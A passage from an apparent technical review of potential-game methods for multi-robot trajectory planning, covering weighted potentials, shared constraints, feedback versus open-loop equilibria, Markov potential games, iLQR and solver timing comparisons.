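Bhatt and colleagues multiply the second equation by the weight w_k and set λ_k = w_k·ξ_k, which makes the first two terms agree. But applying the same rule at the previous step gives λ_{k−1} = w_{k−1}·ξ_{k−1}, while the multiplied equation contains w_k·ξ_{k−1}. These are equal only if w_k = w_{k−1} or ξ_{k−1} is zero. In the one-agent example at u = 3/4, the agent's multiplier must be −1.5 to satisfy the condition for the control and −0.5 to satisfy the condition for the state.

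The paper's numerical check could not have revealed this, because both weights were 1 throughout. Bhatt and colleagues compared the potential's minimiser with the exact equilibrium of a two-agent linear-quadratic game from 200 random starting points, and the trajectories agreed to within numerical precision.

Giving each agent one weight for the whole horizon repairs the theorem. It then follows from the inequality used for static games, because a change that cannot lower P cannot lower J_i either. The coefficients c_ij may still vary with time, as long as the ratio of c_ij to c_ji stays fixed for each pair. For example, if two robots both weight clearance five times as heavily in a doorway, the β's stay the same and only the coupling term grows. The published two-agent formula would be wrong here, because it also multiplies the tracking costs by five while the robots are in the doorway.

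### Constraints that everyone must respect

So far, coming too close has raised an agent's cost, but engineers often prefer to forbid it. In one simulation, Bhatt and colleagues require four robots to stay at least 0.3 metres apart. Each robot's permitted moves then depend on where the others are, and the solution concept becomes the generalized Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can lower its cost by switching alone to another plan that is still permitted. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, studied games in which every player's constraints may depend on everyone's strategies.

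Potentials still work under such constraints if all the agents share them. Let z* minimise P over the set of permitted joint plans. If agent i deviates alone, it must still satisfy the constraints, so the new joint plan is also in that set. P is therefore no lower there than at z*, and neither is agent i's cost. *Decomposition algorithms for generalized potential games* (Facchinei, Piccialli and Sciandrone, 2011) includes this sharing in its definition by requiring that, given the others' choices, each player's options are exactly those that keep the joint plan in one common set. A limit on an agent's own controls causes no difficulty, since no other agent's deviation can violate it.

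*Efficient Constrained Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization using Dynamic Potential Games* (Bhatt, Jia and Mehr, 2022) couples the agents only through constraints. Each agent's cost depends only on its own state and control, so the potential is the sum of the costs. The paper's theorem is stated for general dynamics, but it holds only when the agents' dynamics are decoupled. The costs in the downwash example meet the theorem's condition, but minimising their sum did not give an equilibrium. The 2023 paper assumes decoupled dynamics even for two quadcopters carrying a rod, and models the rod as a constraint on the distance between them.

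Constraints are another reason a solver can miss the global minimum. A rule that keeps robots apart leaves a hole in the set of permitted plans, and standard methods can get stuck on the wrong side of it. Facchinei and colleagues give an example in which three players share a single cost and the third player's move z must satisfy z² ≥ 1. The usual optimality conditions hold at (1, 1, −1), where the cost is 1, but the third player could reduce the cost to −3 by switching to z = 1.

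### Which equilibrium does the minimiser give?

Shared constraints tend to produce many equilibria. If the passing example has a rule that the clearance must be at least 3 instead of a penalty, each agent's cost is only its effort, u1² or u2², and together they must satisfy u1 + u2 ≥ 3. Each agent moves just enough to meet the constraint given the other's move, so if agent 2 moves by 2, agent 1 moves by 1. Every split of the 3 units is therefore an equilibrium, from (0, 3) to (3, 0).

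Minimising u1² + u2² picks the even split, (1.5, 1.5). Since neither agent's cost depends on the other's move, β_1·u1² + β_2·u2² is a weighted potential for any positive β_1 and β_2. With β_1 = 3 and β_2 = 1, the minimum is at (0.75, 2.25). Sagratella (2017), in *Algorithms for generalized potential games with mixed-integer variables*, points out that giving an agent a heavier weight favours that agent, so the engineer can use the weights to choose among equilibria. Sagratella also suggests potentials that are not weighted sums, such as one that favours equal treatment by heavily penalising whichever agent is furthest above a reference cost.

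This freedom disappears if the costs themselves are coupled, because β_i·c_ij = β_j·c_ji fixes the ratio of β_i to β_j for every pair that interacts. The penalty version also approaches the unequal split above if the weights on clearance are b and 3b and b becomes very large.

The agents have to use the same weights. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that each agent can solve its own copy of the single problem and carry out its own part, although they acknowledge that the agents may need some way to coordinate when there are several equilibria. If agent 1 solves the problem with β_1 = 3 and agent 2 solves it with equal weights, they move by 0.75 and 1.5. The clearance is then 2.25, which breaks the rule even though each computed a correct equilibrium.

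Many game solvers make a choice of this kind implicitly. A shared constraint has a Lagrange multiplier for each agent, which measures how much that agent's cost would fall if the constraint were slightly looser. The usual assumption is that the multipliers are equal, which gives a normalized or variational equilibrium. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) makes this assumption because computing generalized equilibria without such a restriction is hard. Minimising an exact potential also gives equal multipliers under the usual regularity conditions. With a weighted potential, agent i's multiplier is w_i times the multiplier in the single minimisation problem. (The appendix of the 2023 paper leaves out this factor.) At (0.75, 2.25), the agents' multipliers are 1.5 and 4.5.

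*Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2025) gives a case where the equal-multiplier, or normalized, equilibrium looks like an odd prediction. Car 1 is alone in its lane. Car 2 starts at 0.5 in the other lane, with car 3 ahead of it at 0.75. Car 2 tries to get far ahead, car 3 tries to hold it back to help car 1, and car 2 may not end up beyond car 3. In the normalized solution, car 3 drives forward to 1.125 with car 2 right behind it, though one would expect car 3 to stay put, which takes no effort. It is also an equilibrium for cars 2 and 3 to stop together anywhere between 0.75 and 1.125.

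This race has an exact potential, and minimising it also gives 1.125. In the potential, car 2's progress justifies the effort car 3 makes to allow it, even though car 3 does not want car 2 to progress. The weights can again be chosen freely, and with a weight of 9 on car 3 and 1 on car 2, the cars stop at 0.825. Pustilnik and Borrelli reach the other equilibria equivalently, by scaling each agent's multiplier, and they interpret a smaller factor as a more aggressive agent.

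Some equilibria cannot be found by minimising any potential. In one of Sagratella's examples, two agents each want to advance as far as possible, up to 4. Agent 2 can stop only at whole numbers, and agent 1 must not be ahead of agent 2 or more than half a unit behind. Both agents at 0 is an equilibrium, because neither can advance alone, and so are both at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Minimising a potential always puts both at 4. Sagratella proves that when the costs are not coupled, a minimiser is always Pareto optimal, meaning that no other permitted plan would make one agent better off without making another worse off. This is useful to a designer who controls all the robots, but less useful for predicting how strangers will behave, since they may settle at one of the other equilibria.

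### When only one agent is responsible

Potential-game methods assume that all agents are equally responsible for satisfying the shared constraints, which *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2024) states explicitly for its own games. Traffic rules often divide this responsibility unequally. For example, a driver changing lanes has to leave room for the cars already in the new lane, whose drivers don't have to make room in return.

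Suppose that only agent 2 must ensure that u1 + u2 ≥ 3. Agent 1 then has no reason to move, and agent 2 has to move by 3, so the only equilibrium is (0, 3). Minimising u1² + u2² subject to the constraint still gives (1.5, 1.5), which is not an equilibrium because agent 1 can return to 0 and reduce its cost from 2.25 to 0. The proof fails because agent 1's deviation leaves the set over which (1.5, 1.5) is the minimum. The costs still have an exact potential, so none of the tests on costs would reveal the problem, and an engineer has to check separately which agents each constraint binds.

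*Equilibrium Computation of Generalized Nash Games* (2021) proposes a distributed algorithm for games with such non-shared constraints, without relying on a potential. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (Kulkarni and Shanbhag, 2012) instead changes the game so that every agent is bound by everyone's constraints. Any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, since the change only removes options. But the modified game usually has additional equilibria, and the minimiser of the potential may be one of those. In the passing example it always is, because (0, 3) is at the end of the range of equilibria and minimising a weighted sum of the two efforts reaches it only in the limit as the weight on agent 1 grows without bound.

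## Plans fixed in advance and policies that react

In the proof that a minimiser of the potential is an equilibrium, one agent deviates while the others keep their strategies. If those strategies are open-loop plans, the others' controls stay the same. With feedback policies, the others keep their policies, but their controls change as soon as the deviation changes the state. A game can therefore have a potential over open-loop plans and none over feedback policies.

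### The passing example in two steps

Suppose the two agents now have two time steps in which to move aside. Their first moves are u1 and u2, which leave a shortfall of s_1 = 3 − u1 − u2. Their second moves are u1′ and u2′, which leave s_2 = s_1 − u1′ − u2′. Each agent pays for its own effort and for the final shortfall:

J_i = u_i² + u_i′² + s_2².

For open-loop plans, the potential P is the sum of all four squared moves plus the squared final shortfall, s_2². P is smallest when every move is 0.6, which leaves a final shortfall of 0.6 and gives each agent a cost of 1.08.

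We can find the feedback equilibrium by working backwards. In the second step, the agents play the one-step game with a shortfall of s_1, so each moves by s_1/3 and has a remaining cost of 2s_1²/9. In the first step, each agent therefore minimises u_i² + 2s_1²/9, which gives u_i = 2s_1/9. The first moves are about 0.46 and the second moves about 0.69. Each agent's cost is about 1.17, which is higher than under open-loop plans because each agent moves less in the first step, knowing that the other will make up for part of the difference in the second.

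Feedback equilibria have an important advantage over open-loop plans, which do not adjust to disturbances. As *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (2020) points out, feedback equilibria are subgame perfect, meaning that the policies are still an equilibrium if a disturbance pushes the system into another state.

Feedback rules obtained by minimising the potential P need not be a feedback equilibrium of the original game. A solver like iLQR returns a trajectory together with feedback gains, which specify how to correct the controls if the state differs from the plan. In this example, minimising P gives the rules u_i = s_0/5, where s_0 = 3 is the initial shortfall, and u_i′ = s_1/3. If agent 2 follows them, agent 1 can lower its cost from 1.08 to 1.05 by reducing its first move from 0.6 to about 0.44. This raises s_1 from 1.8 to 1.96, so agent 2 moves 0.65 instead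 of 0.6 in the second step. P rises from 1.80 to 1.84 because it includes agent 2's additional effort. Weighting the first-step efforts by 1.5 in P would give the correct gains, but finding that weight requires solving the feedback game.

### Almost only identical costs

Could some other function be a potential over feedback rules? Hosseinirad, Salizzoni and colleagues (2023), in *On Linear Quadratic Potential Games*, answer this for games in which two agents steer a single number x:

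x_{t+1} = a·x_t + m_1·u_{1,t} + m_2·u_{2,t}.

Each agent's cost at a given time is a weighted sum of x², u_1², u_2² and the product u_1·u_2, and the two agents may have different weights. For feedback, the paper considers linear rules, u_{i,t} = −K_{i,t}·x_t. A strategy is then a list of gains K, and one can apply the derivative test to the gains in the same way as to the controls. The test gives these necessary and sufficient conditions from the second step onwards:

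| Weight on | Potential over open-loop plans | Potential over feedback rules |
|---|---|---|
| x² (the state that results) | Must be the same for both agents | Must be the same for both agents |
| u_1·u_2 | Must be the same | Must be the same |
| u_1² and u_2² | May differ | Must be the same |

In the first step, both cases require only that m_1·m_2 times the weight on x_1², plus half the weight on u_{1,0}·u_{2,0}, be the same for both agents. This condition is looser than the later ones because the agents react to an initial state that neither can change. In every later step, a potential over feedback rules requires the agents to have identical costs, including the same weight on agent 2's effort.

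The two-step passing example, with the shortfall as its state, has equal state costs but different control costs. It passes the open-loop test and fails the feedback test. With the rules written as u_i = k_i·s_0 and u_i′ = k_i′·s_1, the failure appears in the cross-derivatives of J1 and J2 with respect to k_1 and k_2′. The term s_2² contributes equally to both, but J2 also contains agent 2's second-step effort, (k_2′·s_1)², which adds −4·k_2′·s_0·s_1 to its cross-derivative. J1 has no such term, because agent 1's first gain changes agent 2's second-step effort but that effort counts only in J2.

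Rescaling the costs does not help, because the cross-derivatives with respect to k_1′ and k_2′ already agree and any unequal rescaling would make them differ. Allowing more complicated rules does not help either, because a potential over all feedback rules would also be a potential over the linear ones.

These results correct two earlier papers, one by Zazo and colleagues and one by Aprem and Roberts. Both claimed that games have a potential under full-state feedback when the agents share a state cost and each has a cost on its own control. Hosseinirad and colleagues show that such games have a potential only over open-loop plans.

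Their proof covers a one-dimensional state. They expect that more dimensions will not relax the conditions in general, although particular dynamics might allow slightly weaker ones. The mechanism doesn't depend on a shared state. If robot 2 sees robot 1 change course and swerves in response, robot 2's tracking cost changes, even though robot 1 has no physical influence on it. The construction in *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games* (2026) has the same limitation. It works for open-loop controls but fails when a change in one agent's policy can affect everyone's states and controls. The paper also notes that the two kinds of control become equivalent in the limit of infinitely many agents.

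Fonseca-Morales gives conditions under which the feedback solution of a single control problem is still an equilibrium. One is that the agents' actions do not affect the state, as when firms react to the weather. Another is that the remainder in an agent's cost is the same in every state once the other agents' rules are given. Games with identical costs meet this condition trivially because they have no remainder. One of her examples has a remainder of exp(−|a|/|x|), where a is the other agents' controls and x is the state. Under linear rules, a is proportional to x, so the ratio is constant. Few real costs have this form. In the passing example, agent 1's remainder includes −(k_2′·s_1)², which depends on the state.

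### Reacting only to one's own state

Hosseinirad and colleagues obtain a larger class of potential games by restricting what the agents react to. The dynamics are decoupled, and each agent sets its control in proportion to its own state alone. The argument for open-loop plans then applies, as it does in Guo and Zhang's distributed games. The game is a potential game if, for every pair of agents i and j, both agents' costs have the same weight on products of x_i and x_j and the same weight on u_i·u_j. All the other weights may differ.

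Formation control is an example. Each vehicle pays for its own energy and for its formation error, which is the sum over the other vehicles of

w_ij·|x_i − x_j − d_ij|²,

where d_ij is the desired offset between vehicles i and j. The game has a potential if w_ij = w_ji for every pair, and the potential is the total energy plus each pair's error counted once. Firms that sell from their own stocks, at a price that falls linearly with total sales, also qualify.

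The restriction loses much of the benefit of feedback, because a vehicle will correct its own errors but will not respond if a neighbour drifts out of position. Its own state is informative about the neighbour only if their initial states are correlated. The paper shows that if the initial states are uncorrelated (their products average to zero), each agent's best rule does not depend on the others' rules or dynamics, so the game separates into individual control problems.

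The paper also concludes that every game in this class has an equilibrium, but this requires another assumption. Suppose two agents move once, to x1 = 1 + u1 and x2 = 2 + u2, with costs (x1 + 2·x2)² + u1² and (2·x1 + x2)² + u2². Both costs put a weight of 4 on x1·x2, so the conditions hold. However, agent 1's best reply requires u1 + u2 = −2.5, while agent 2's requires u1 + u2 = −2, so there is no equilibrium. The potential is

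x1² + 4·x1·x2 + x2² + u1² + u2²,

which has no minimum. The paper takes for granted that the state cost in the potential cannot be negative if the agents' own state costs cannot, and here it can. Formation control avoids the problem because its potential is a sum of squares.

Even when an equilibrium exists, it can be hard to compute. The standard solution of a linear-quadratic control problem makes every control depend on the whole state, which the agents here cannot observe. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, fails if the initial states are correlated, because the best final gain depends on how the states are correlated by then, and that depends on all the earlier gains.

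The agents can still use gradient descent. Each follows the gradient of its own cost, which equals the gradient of the potential with respect to that agent's gains, and with suitable step sizes the gradient goes to zero. But the point they reach might not be an equilibrium. An existing guarantee that gradient descent finds the global minimum requires a property called quadratic invariance, which a two-agent, two-step example in the paper lacks. Letting each agent use its own past states as well as its current one restores the property.

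### Markov potential games

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied the same question for games with finitely many states and actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an agent's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Agents here maximise rewards instead of minimising costs, which only changes the signs. In *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) call a game a Markov potential game if, for each starting state, some function of all the agents' policies changes by the same amount as an agent's value whenever that agent alone changes its policy. They prove that every such game has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

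Leonardos and colleagues show that a game may not be one of these games even if the immediate rewards in every state form a potential game. In their example, agent A receives 2 and agent B receives nothing in the first state, whatever they do, and in the second state B receives 2 and A receives nothing. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the state changes if their choices differ. Each state is a potential game because its rewards are constant. But in the first state, A wants the choices to match so that the state stays the same, and B wants them to differ. If A's choice is predictable, B can choose the opposite, and A would then do better by switching. The game therefore has no equilibrium without randomisation, so it cannot have a potential.

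A game between agents with similar interests can also lack an exact potential. Suppose two agents play a version of the battle of the sexes, and play again only if both choose a particular option. The stage game has a potential, so each agent's reward is a shared part plus a remainder that depends only on the other agent's action. But each agent's policy also affects how many times they play, and therefore how often it receives the remainder. The total remainder it receives thus depends on its own policy, and the full game has no exact potential.

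A potential in every state is not necessary either. Suppose two agents play a zero-sum game, and in the next step each receives the reward the other just got, scaled up to cancel the discounting. Both agents then receive the same total over the two steps. Leonardos and colleagues combine this with an ordinary potential game, from which the agents occasionally return at random to the zero-sum game. The resulting game is a Markov potential game even though one of its states is purely competitive.

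The sufficient conditions are restrictive. If every state is a potential game, it is enough that the agents' actions do not affect the next state, or that all agents receive identical rewards. The first condition is of little use for robots, whose actions are meant to change their position. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) calls the definition "rather strong and difficult to verify", and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, also lists only sufficient conditions.

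When a potential exists, agents can learn separately. If each follows the gradient of its own value, together they climb the potential. *Gradient play in stochastic games* gives a bound on the number of steps that grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, whereas the bound for learning one joint policy grows with their product. For ten agents with five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is almost ten million. But joint learning can find the best policy overall, while separate learning only finds some equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues show that if the agents have to estimate gradients from experience, the number of iterations needed to get within ε of an equilibrium grows like 1/ε⁶ instead of 1/ε².

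### When only some agents react

In the framework of S K and colleagues, both, one or neither of any two agents may observe the other at each time step. Each agent has a separate optimisation problem for every time step, and these problems form a network. If agent i observes agent j, j's problem at one step is linked to i's problem at the next, because j must account for i's reaction. For linear-quadratic games, the researchers derive equations for the equilibrium from this network and apply the method to three agents with a cyclic observation pattern.

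An agent can be worse off when it alone observes the state. In the two-step passing example, suppose agent 1 commits to both moves at the start, while agent 2 sees s_1 before choosing its second move. Agent 2's best second move is then (s_1 − u1′)/2, where u1′ is agent 1's planned second move, so agent 2 makes up for half of any additional shortfall. In equilibrium, agent 1's first move is 1/3 and the other three moves are each 2/3. Agent 1's cost is 1 and agent 2's is about 1.33, compared with 1.08 each if neither reacts. One reacting agent is also enough to eliminate the potential, because agent 1's first move now affects agent 2's later effort.

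The distinction also matters for prediction. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (2023) studies the inverse problem of inferring agents' costs from their behaviour, and warns that methods that assume open-loop plans may infer the wrong costs for agents who use feedback. The two-agent zero-sum game with linear dynamics and quadratic costs is an exception. *More Information is Not Always Better* notes that if such a game has a unique open-loop equilibrium and a unique feedback equilibrium, both produce the same trajectory.

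### What replanning recovers

Receding horizon control turns open-loop plans into a feedback rule, because the agents solve the game again from each new state. In the passing example, if a gust of wind leaves s_1 at 2.4 instead of 1.8, replanning makes each agent move by 0.8 in the second step, as in the feedback equilibrium. But the first moves are still 0.6 instead of the feedback equilibrium's 0.46, because each agent treated the other's second move as fixed when planning its first, and so did not anticipate how the other would respond.

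A longer horizon does not remove this difference. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* (Varga, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by van den Broek that, under certain conditions, the replanned rule approaches the open-loop equilibrium of the infinite game as the horizon grows. If the passing agents have unlimited time and each has a cost of u_i² + s² per step, replanning with a very long horizon makes each agent close 36.6% of the shortfall per step, compared with 35.5% in the feedback equilibrium. The difference is small in this example but larger in other games.

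Varga and colleagues reduce the deviation from the feedback trajectory by adding a terminal cost for each agent to the short-horizon game. They tune these costs and the horizon so that the replanned rule satisfies the equations of the feedback equilibrium as closely as possible. In an example with two state variables, the largest deviation was 0.01, compared with 0.14 when they tuned only the horizon. In a second example, with four state variables, the deviation fell from 0.051 to 0.027. They also derive an upper bound on the deviation, but in the second example it was 0.371, about 14 times the actual value. Their tuning does not guarantee a stable system, so an engineer has to check stability afterwards. The tuned terminal costs may also differ between agents, in which case the short-horizon game will generally not have a potential.

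Agents can also replan with feedback games. In *On Finite-Horizon Approximation of an Infinite-Horizon Feedback Nash Equilibrium* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), each agent solves a finite-horizon feedback game at every step and applies only the first control. For linear-quadratic games that satisfy certain conditions, the agents' costs approach those of an infinite-horizon feedback equilibrium as all the horizons grow, and the bound on the gap shrinks geometrically with the shortest horizon. This method usually gives up the single objective, because the finite-horizon feedback games rarely have a potential.

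An open-loop potential also helps with stability. With a single controller, engineers often prove that replanning is stable by showing that the optimal cost falls at every step. According to Tatarenko and Bemporad's *Stability Filters for Receding-Horizon Games* (2026), this argument fails outside potential games because there is no single optimal cost, and replanning agents can destabilise one another even if each would be stable alone. They propose a filter that changes the agents' joint plan as little as possible while forcing a chosen measure of distance from a resting point to shrink at every step. For stable linear dynamics and a class of quadratic games, they prove that such a plan always exists. The filtered plan may not be an equilibrium, but the most that any agent could gain by deviating shrinks exponentially as the system settles.

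## Minimising the potential with iLQR

Any single-agent trajectory optimiser can minimise the potential over all the agents' controls. Kavuncu and colleagues chose iLQR, which had worked well on many kinds of robot, and called the resulting method potential iLQR.

Engineers can solve a control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs exactly, in one backward pass through time. But robot dynamics are rarely linear, and collision penalties are rarely quadratic. iLQR therefore approximates the problem around a trial trajectory, solves the approximation, moves the trial trajectory towards the solution and repeats.

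### One iteration, step by step

In discrete time, the task is to minimise

P = p(x_0, u_0) + … + p(x_{T−1}, u_{T−1}) + s̄(x_T),

where x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) and f combines the agents' separate dynamics. Potential iLQR starts with all controls at zero and simulates the agents forward. This gives the first trial trajectory, x̄_k and ū_k, in which a car, for example, simply keeps its initial speed and heading.

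Small deviations from the trial trajectory, δx_k and δu_k, approximately obey

δx_{k+1} = A_k·δx_k + B_k·δu_k,

where A_k and B_k contain the derivatives of f. The solver also replaces p and s̄ with quadratic functions that have the same slopes and curvatures at the trial trajectory. With decoupled dynamics, each agent has its own block in A_k and B_k, so the agents are linked only by the curvature of the coupling costs.

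The backward pass finds the best correction at each step, starting from the last. Let V be the lowest cost from a given step onwards, as a function of δx. Subscripts denote derivatives, so V_x is the slope of V and V_xx its curvature. At the end of the horizon, V_x = s̄_x and V_xx = s̄_xx. For the earlier steps, Shigematsu, Hoshino and Furutani (2024), in *Iterative Linear Quadratic Regulator With Variational Equation-Based Discretization*, give these formulas, where ⁺ marks a value from the following step and ᵀ a transpose:

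- Q_x = p_x + AᵀV_x⁺
- Q_u = p_u + BᵀV_x⁺
- Q_xx = p_xx + AᵀV_xx⁺A
- Q_uu = p_uu + BᵀV_xx⁺B
- Q_ux = p_ux + BᵀV_xx⁺A

Q is the cost of the present step plus the lowest cost afterwards. It is smallest at δu = d + K·δx, with

d = −Q_uu⁻¹Q_u and K = −Q_uu⁻¹Q_ux.

The solver then sets V_x = Q_x + Q_uxᵀd and V_xx = Q_xx + Q_uxᵀK, and moves on to the step before. This is the Riccati recursion. (The full formulas also contain second derivatives of f. iLQR drops them, and the older method that keeps them is differential dynamic programming.)

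The forward pass simulates the true dynamics with the new controls

û_k = ū_k + γ·d_k + K_k·(x̂_k − x̄_k),

where x̂_k is the new trajectory and γ is a step size between 0 and 1. The K term is needed because changes to the earlier controls have already moved the state.

The two-step passing example uses both terms, with the shortfall as the state. In the trial trajectory neither agent moves, so the shortfall stays at 3 and P is 9. At the end of the horizon, V_x = 6 and V_xx = 2. The backward pass gives each agent d = 1 and K = 1/3 for the second move, and d = 0.6 and K = 0.2 for the first. In the forward pass with γ = 1, both agents first move by 0.6, which reduces the shortfall to 1.8. That is 1.2 less than in the trial trajectory, so each second move is 1 − 1.2/3 = 0.6. P falls to 1.8, its minimum. Without the K term, each agent would move by 1 in the second step, and together they would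 overshoot the clearance they need.

One iteration was enough here because the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. In other problems, a full step can take the trajectory so far that the approximation no longer holds, and P may rise. Shigematsu and colleagues try γ = 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 and keep the trajectory with the lowest cost. *Random Finite Set Theory and Centralized Control of Large Collaborative Swarms* (2018) describes another common line search, which starts at γ = 1 and reduces it until the actual change in cost compares well enough with the predicted change,

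γ·Σ dᵀQ_u + (γ²/2)·Σ dᵀQ_uu·d.

In the passing example, this predicts a change of −7.2 at γ = 1, which is exactly what happens.

The formula for d gives a minimum only if Q_uu is positive definite, meaning that the cost curves upwards in every direction of control. Collision penalties can violate this condition. The penalty (d − d_prox)², where d is now the distance between two robots, curves downwards when one of them moves sideways relative to the line between them. The curvature in that direction is −2(d_prox − d)/d, which is −2 for robots 1.2 metres apart with a threshold of 2.4. The usual remedy is to add a positive number μ to the diagonal of Q_uu, which makes the steps smaller and safer. *On Global and Local Convergence of Iterative Linear Quadratic Optimization Algorithms* (2022) notes that the original iLQR had no such term and that adding one leads to convergence guarantees. The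 published outline of potential iLQR includes neither this term nor a line search, so implementers should add both.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) suggests deciding when to stop iterating by checking for a small reduction in cost, small corrections d, small gradients, and agreement between the predicted and actual improvement. It advises against relying on any one of these signs. A solver should also report failure if μ grows very large or if no step size lowers the cost.

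### Solvers that keep the agents' costs separate

*Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) adapts iLQR to games that need not have a potential. Its solver, iLQGames, makes a separate quadratic model of each agent's cost, so the backward pass has N functions V instead of one. Each agent's best K depends on the other agents' K, so the solver finds them all together by solving coupled Riccati equations, which gives a set of feedback strategies.

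A line search on cost makes no sense without a single objective, so Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use a small fixed step size, such as 0.01. They report that the method typically converges but have no guarantee that it will.

It is also less clear what the solver has found when it does converge. *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019) describes the result as a local equilibrium. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues more carefully say that the strategies are an equilibrium of the final approximation. That approximation leaves out some of the ways one agent's controls affect another's cost, so the strategies may not be a local equilibrium of the original game.

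Fridovich-Keil and colleagues put the work per time step at O(n³) for iLQR and O(N³n³) for iLQGames, where n is the dimension of the joint state. The n³ comes from multiplying n × n matrices, as in AᵀV_xx⁺A. iLQGames finds all the agents' gains by solving one linear system with a row for every control of every agent. The bound allows each agent up to n controls, so the system can have Nn rows and take on the order of (Nn)³ operations to solve.

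For most robots, this overstates the difference. If each robot has four states and two controls, the linear system has only n/2 rows, and the main extra work is updating N functions V instead of one. An iteration of iLQGames then takes roughly N times as much computation as one of iLQR. The number of agents still affects the O(n³) term, because n is the total number of states over all the agents, so doubling the number of robots makes each iteration of potential iLQR take about eight times as long.

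Other solvers work directly on the optimality conditions. At an equilibrium, the slope of each agent's cost with respect to its own plan is zero, after allowing for the constraints. ALGAMES solves these conditions for all the agents together, using a variant of Newton's method. PATH is a general-purpose solver for complementarity problems, in which either a constraint holds exactly or its multiplier is zero. A constrained game can be written in this form.

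Zhang and Tsiotras (2026) emphasise in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* that a slope of zero does not guarantee a minimum. Solvers of this kind can return a saddle point at which some agent could gain from even a small change. Their solver modifies its steps to move away from some kinds of saddle point, and it tests its solution for this problem after it converges.

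### Comparisons and flight tests

Kavuncu and colleagues compared potential iLQR with iLQGames on a simulated intersection, where three vehicles had to reach their goals without coming too close to one another. Each vehicle was controlled through its turning rate and acceleration. Over 1,000 random starting positions with a 5-second horizon, potential iLQR took 14 milliseconds on average (standard deviation 8) and iLQGames took 89 milliseconds (standard deviation 50). The two solvers address different problems, however, since iLQGames searches for feedback strategies and potential iLQR searches for an open-loop plan.

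The comparison by Bhatt and colleagues is closer to like for like, because all three methods solve for an open-loop generalized Nash equilibrium. Four robots started near the corners of a 3-metre square and had to swap places diagonally while keeping a minimum separation and staying within control limits. The researchers minimised the potential with ALTRO, which combines iLQR with a method for handling constraints. They tested 200 random starting positions and gave every solver the same initial guess.

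| Solver | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Potential minimisation (ALTRO) | 26 ms | 34 ms |
| PATH | 248 ms | 302 ms |
| ALGAMES | 577 ms | 28 ms |

PATH converged in only 189 of the 200 cases, and its average excludes the other 11, which generally took very long. The large standard deviation for potential minimisation means that a few cases took much longer than the typical 20 milliseconds, which matters for a robot that has to replan on a fixed schedule.

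General game solvers have since become faster. Zhang and Tsiotras report that theirs clearly beats ALGAMES and iLQGames with two to eight simulated cars, and it planned for four miniature race cars in under 130 milliseconds. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) reports that its solver beats both ALGAMES and PATH by a large margin. Neither comparison includes potential minimisation, although Zhang and Tsiotras could have included it. Both of their scenarios have an exact potential, because the cars share their constraints and the only coupling in the costs is a reward for progress that is linear in the cars' positions and so has no cross-derivatives.

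Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, tested potential iLQR on much larger problems. In their games, a car does not know the others' intentions, such as whether a driver wants to go fast or slowly. They treat each possible intention as a separate player, weighted by its probability, and show that the resulting game still has a potential under mild assumptions. They minimised it with potential iLQR and with IPOPT, a general-purpose optimiser:

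| Scenario and number of players | Potential iLQR: time, final cost | IPOPT: time, final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection, 5 | 0.25 s, 919.5 | 1.37 s, 918.3 |
| Intersection, 25 | 40.5 s, 997.6 | 62.5 s, 935.8 |
| Merging, 3 | 0.10 s, 647.0 | 1.15 s, 645.9 |
| Merging, 5 | 0.33 s, 781.3 | 2.37 s, 650.2 |
| Merging, 13 | 3.81 s, 769.7 | 15.7 s, 673.7 |

With five times as many players at the intersection, potential iLQR took 164 times as long, slightly more than the factor of 5³ = 125 expected from O(n³). It was still much faster than iLQGames, which took 254 seconds for five players and did not finish within ten minutes for nine. Huang and colleagues also present a distributed method that is much faster than any of these for large games.

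In September 2026, Qin and colleagues used potential minimisation for planning that is robust to small errors by the other aircraft. Each agent plans against an imagined adversary that, for every time step, alters the other agents' controls within a fixed budget to bring them as close to that agent as possible. If all the aircraft have the same linear dynamics and the same budget, and the coupling cost depends only on distance, the worst case is the same for both members of a pair, so the couplings remain symmetric and the game still has an exact potential. For two to eight agents, solving the robust game took 1.4 to 2 times as long as solving the ordinary one. With eight agents, the median time rose from 1.36 to 1.97 seconds. Qin and colleagues used a general-purpose solver instead of iLQR, and compared the robust version only with other potential-based planners.

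The robust plans widened the gap between two aircraft mainly where there was a real danger of collision. The area between the robust and ordinary trajectories was 0.252 when the aircraft met head-on and 0.109 when they flew in parallel. Raising the weight on distance from 2 to 5 instead changed the trajectories by about the same amount in both cases, 0.516 and 0.449.

Two groups have also flown real quadcopters this way. Besides the exchange of places described at the start, Kavuncu and colleagues had two quadcopters cross while climbing from 1.5 to 2.5 metres. A motion-capture system tracked them, and the planner planned 1 second ahead and sent new waypoints 20 times a second. The quadcopters kept to their nominal paths until they came within the threshold distance at which the coupling cost begins.

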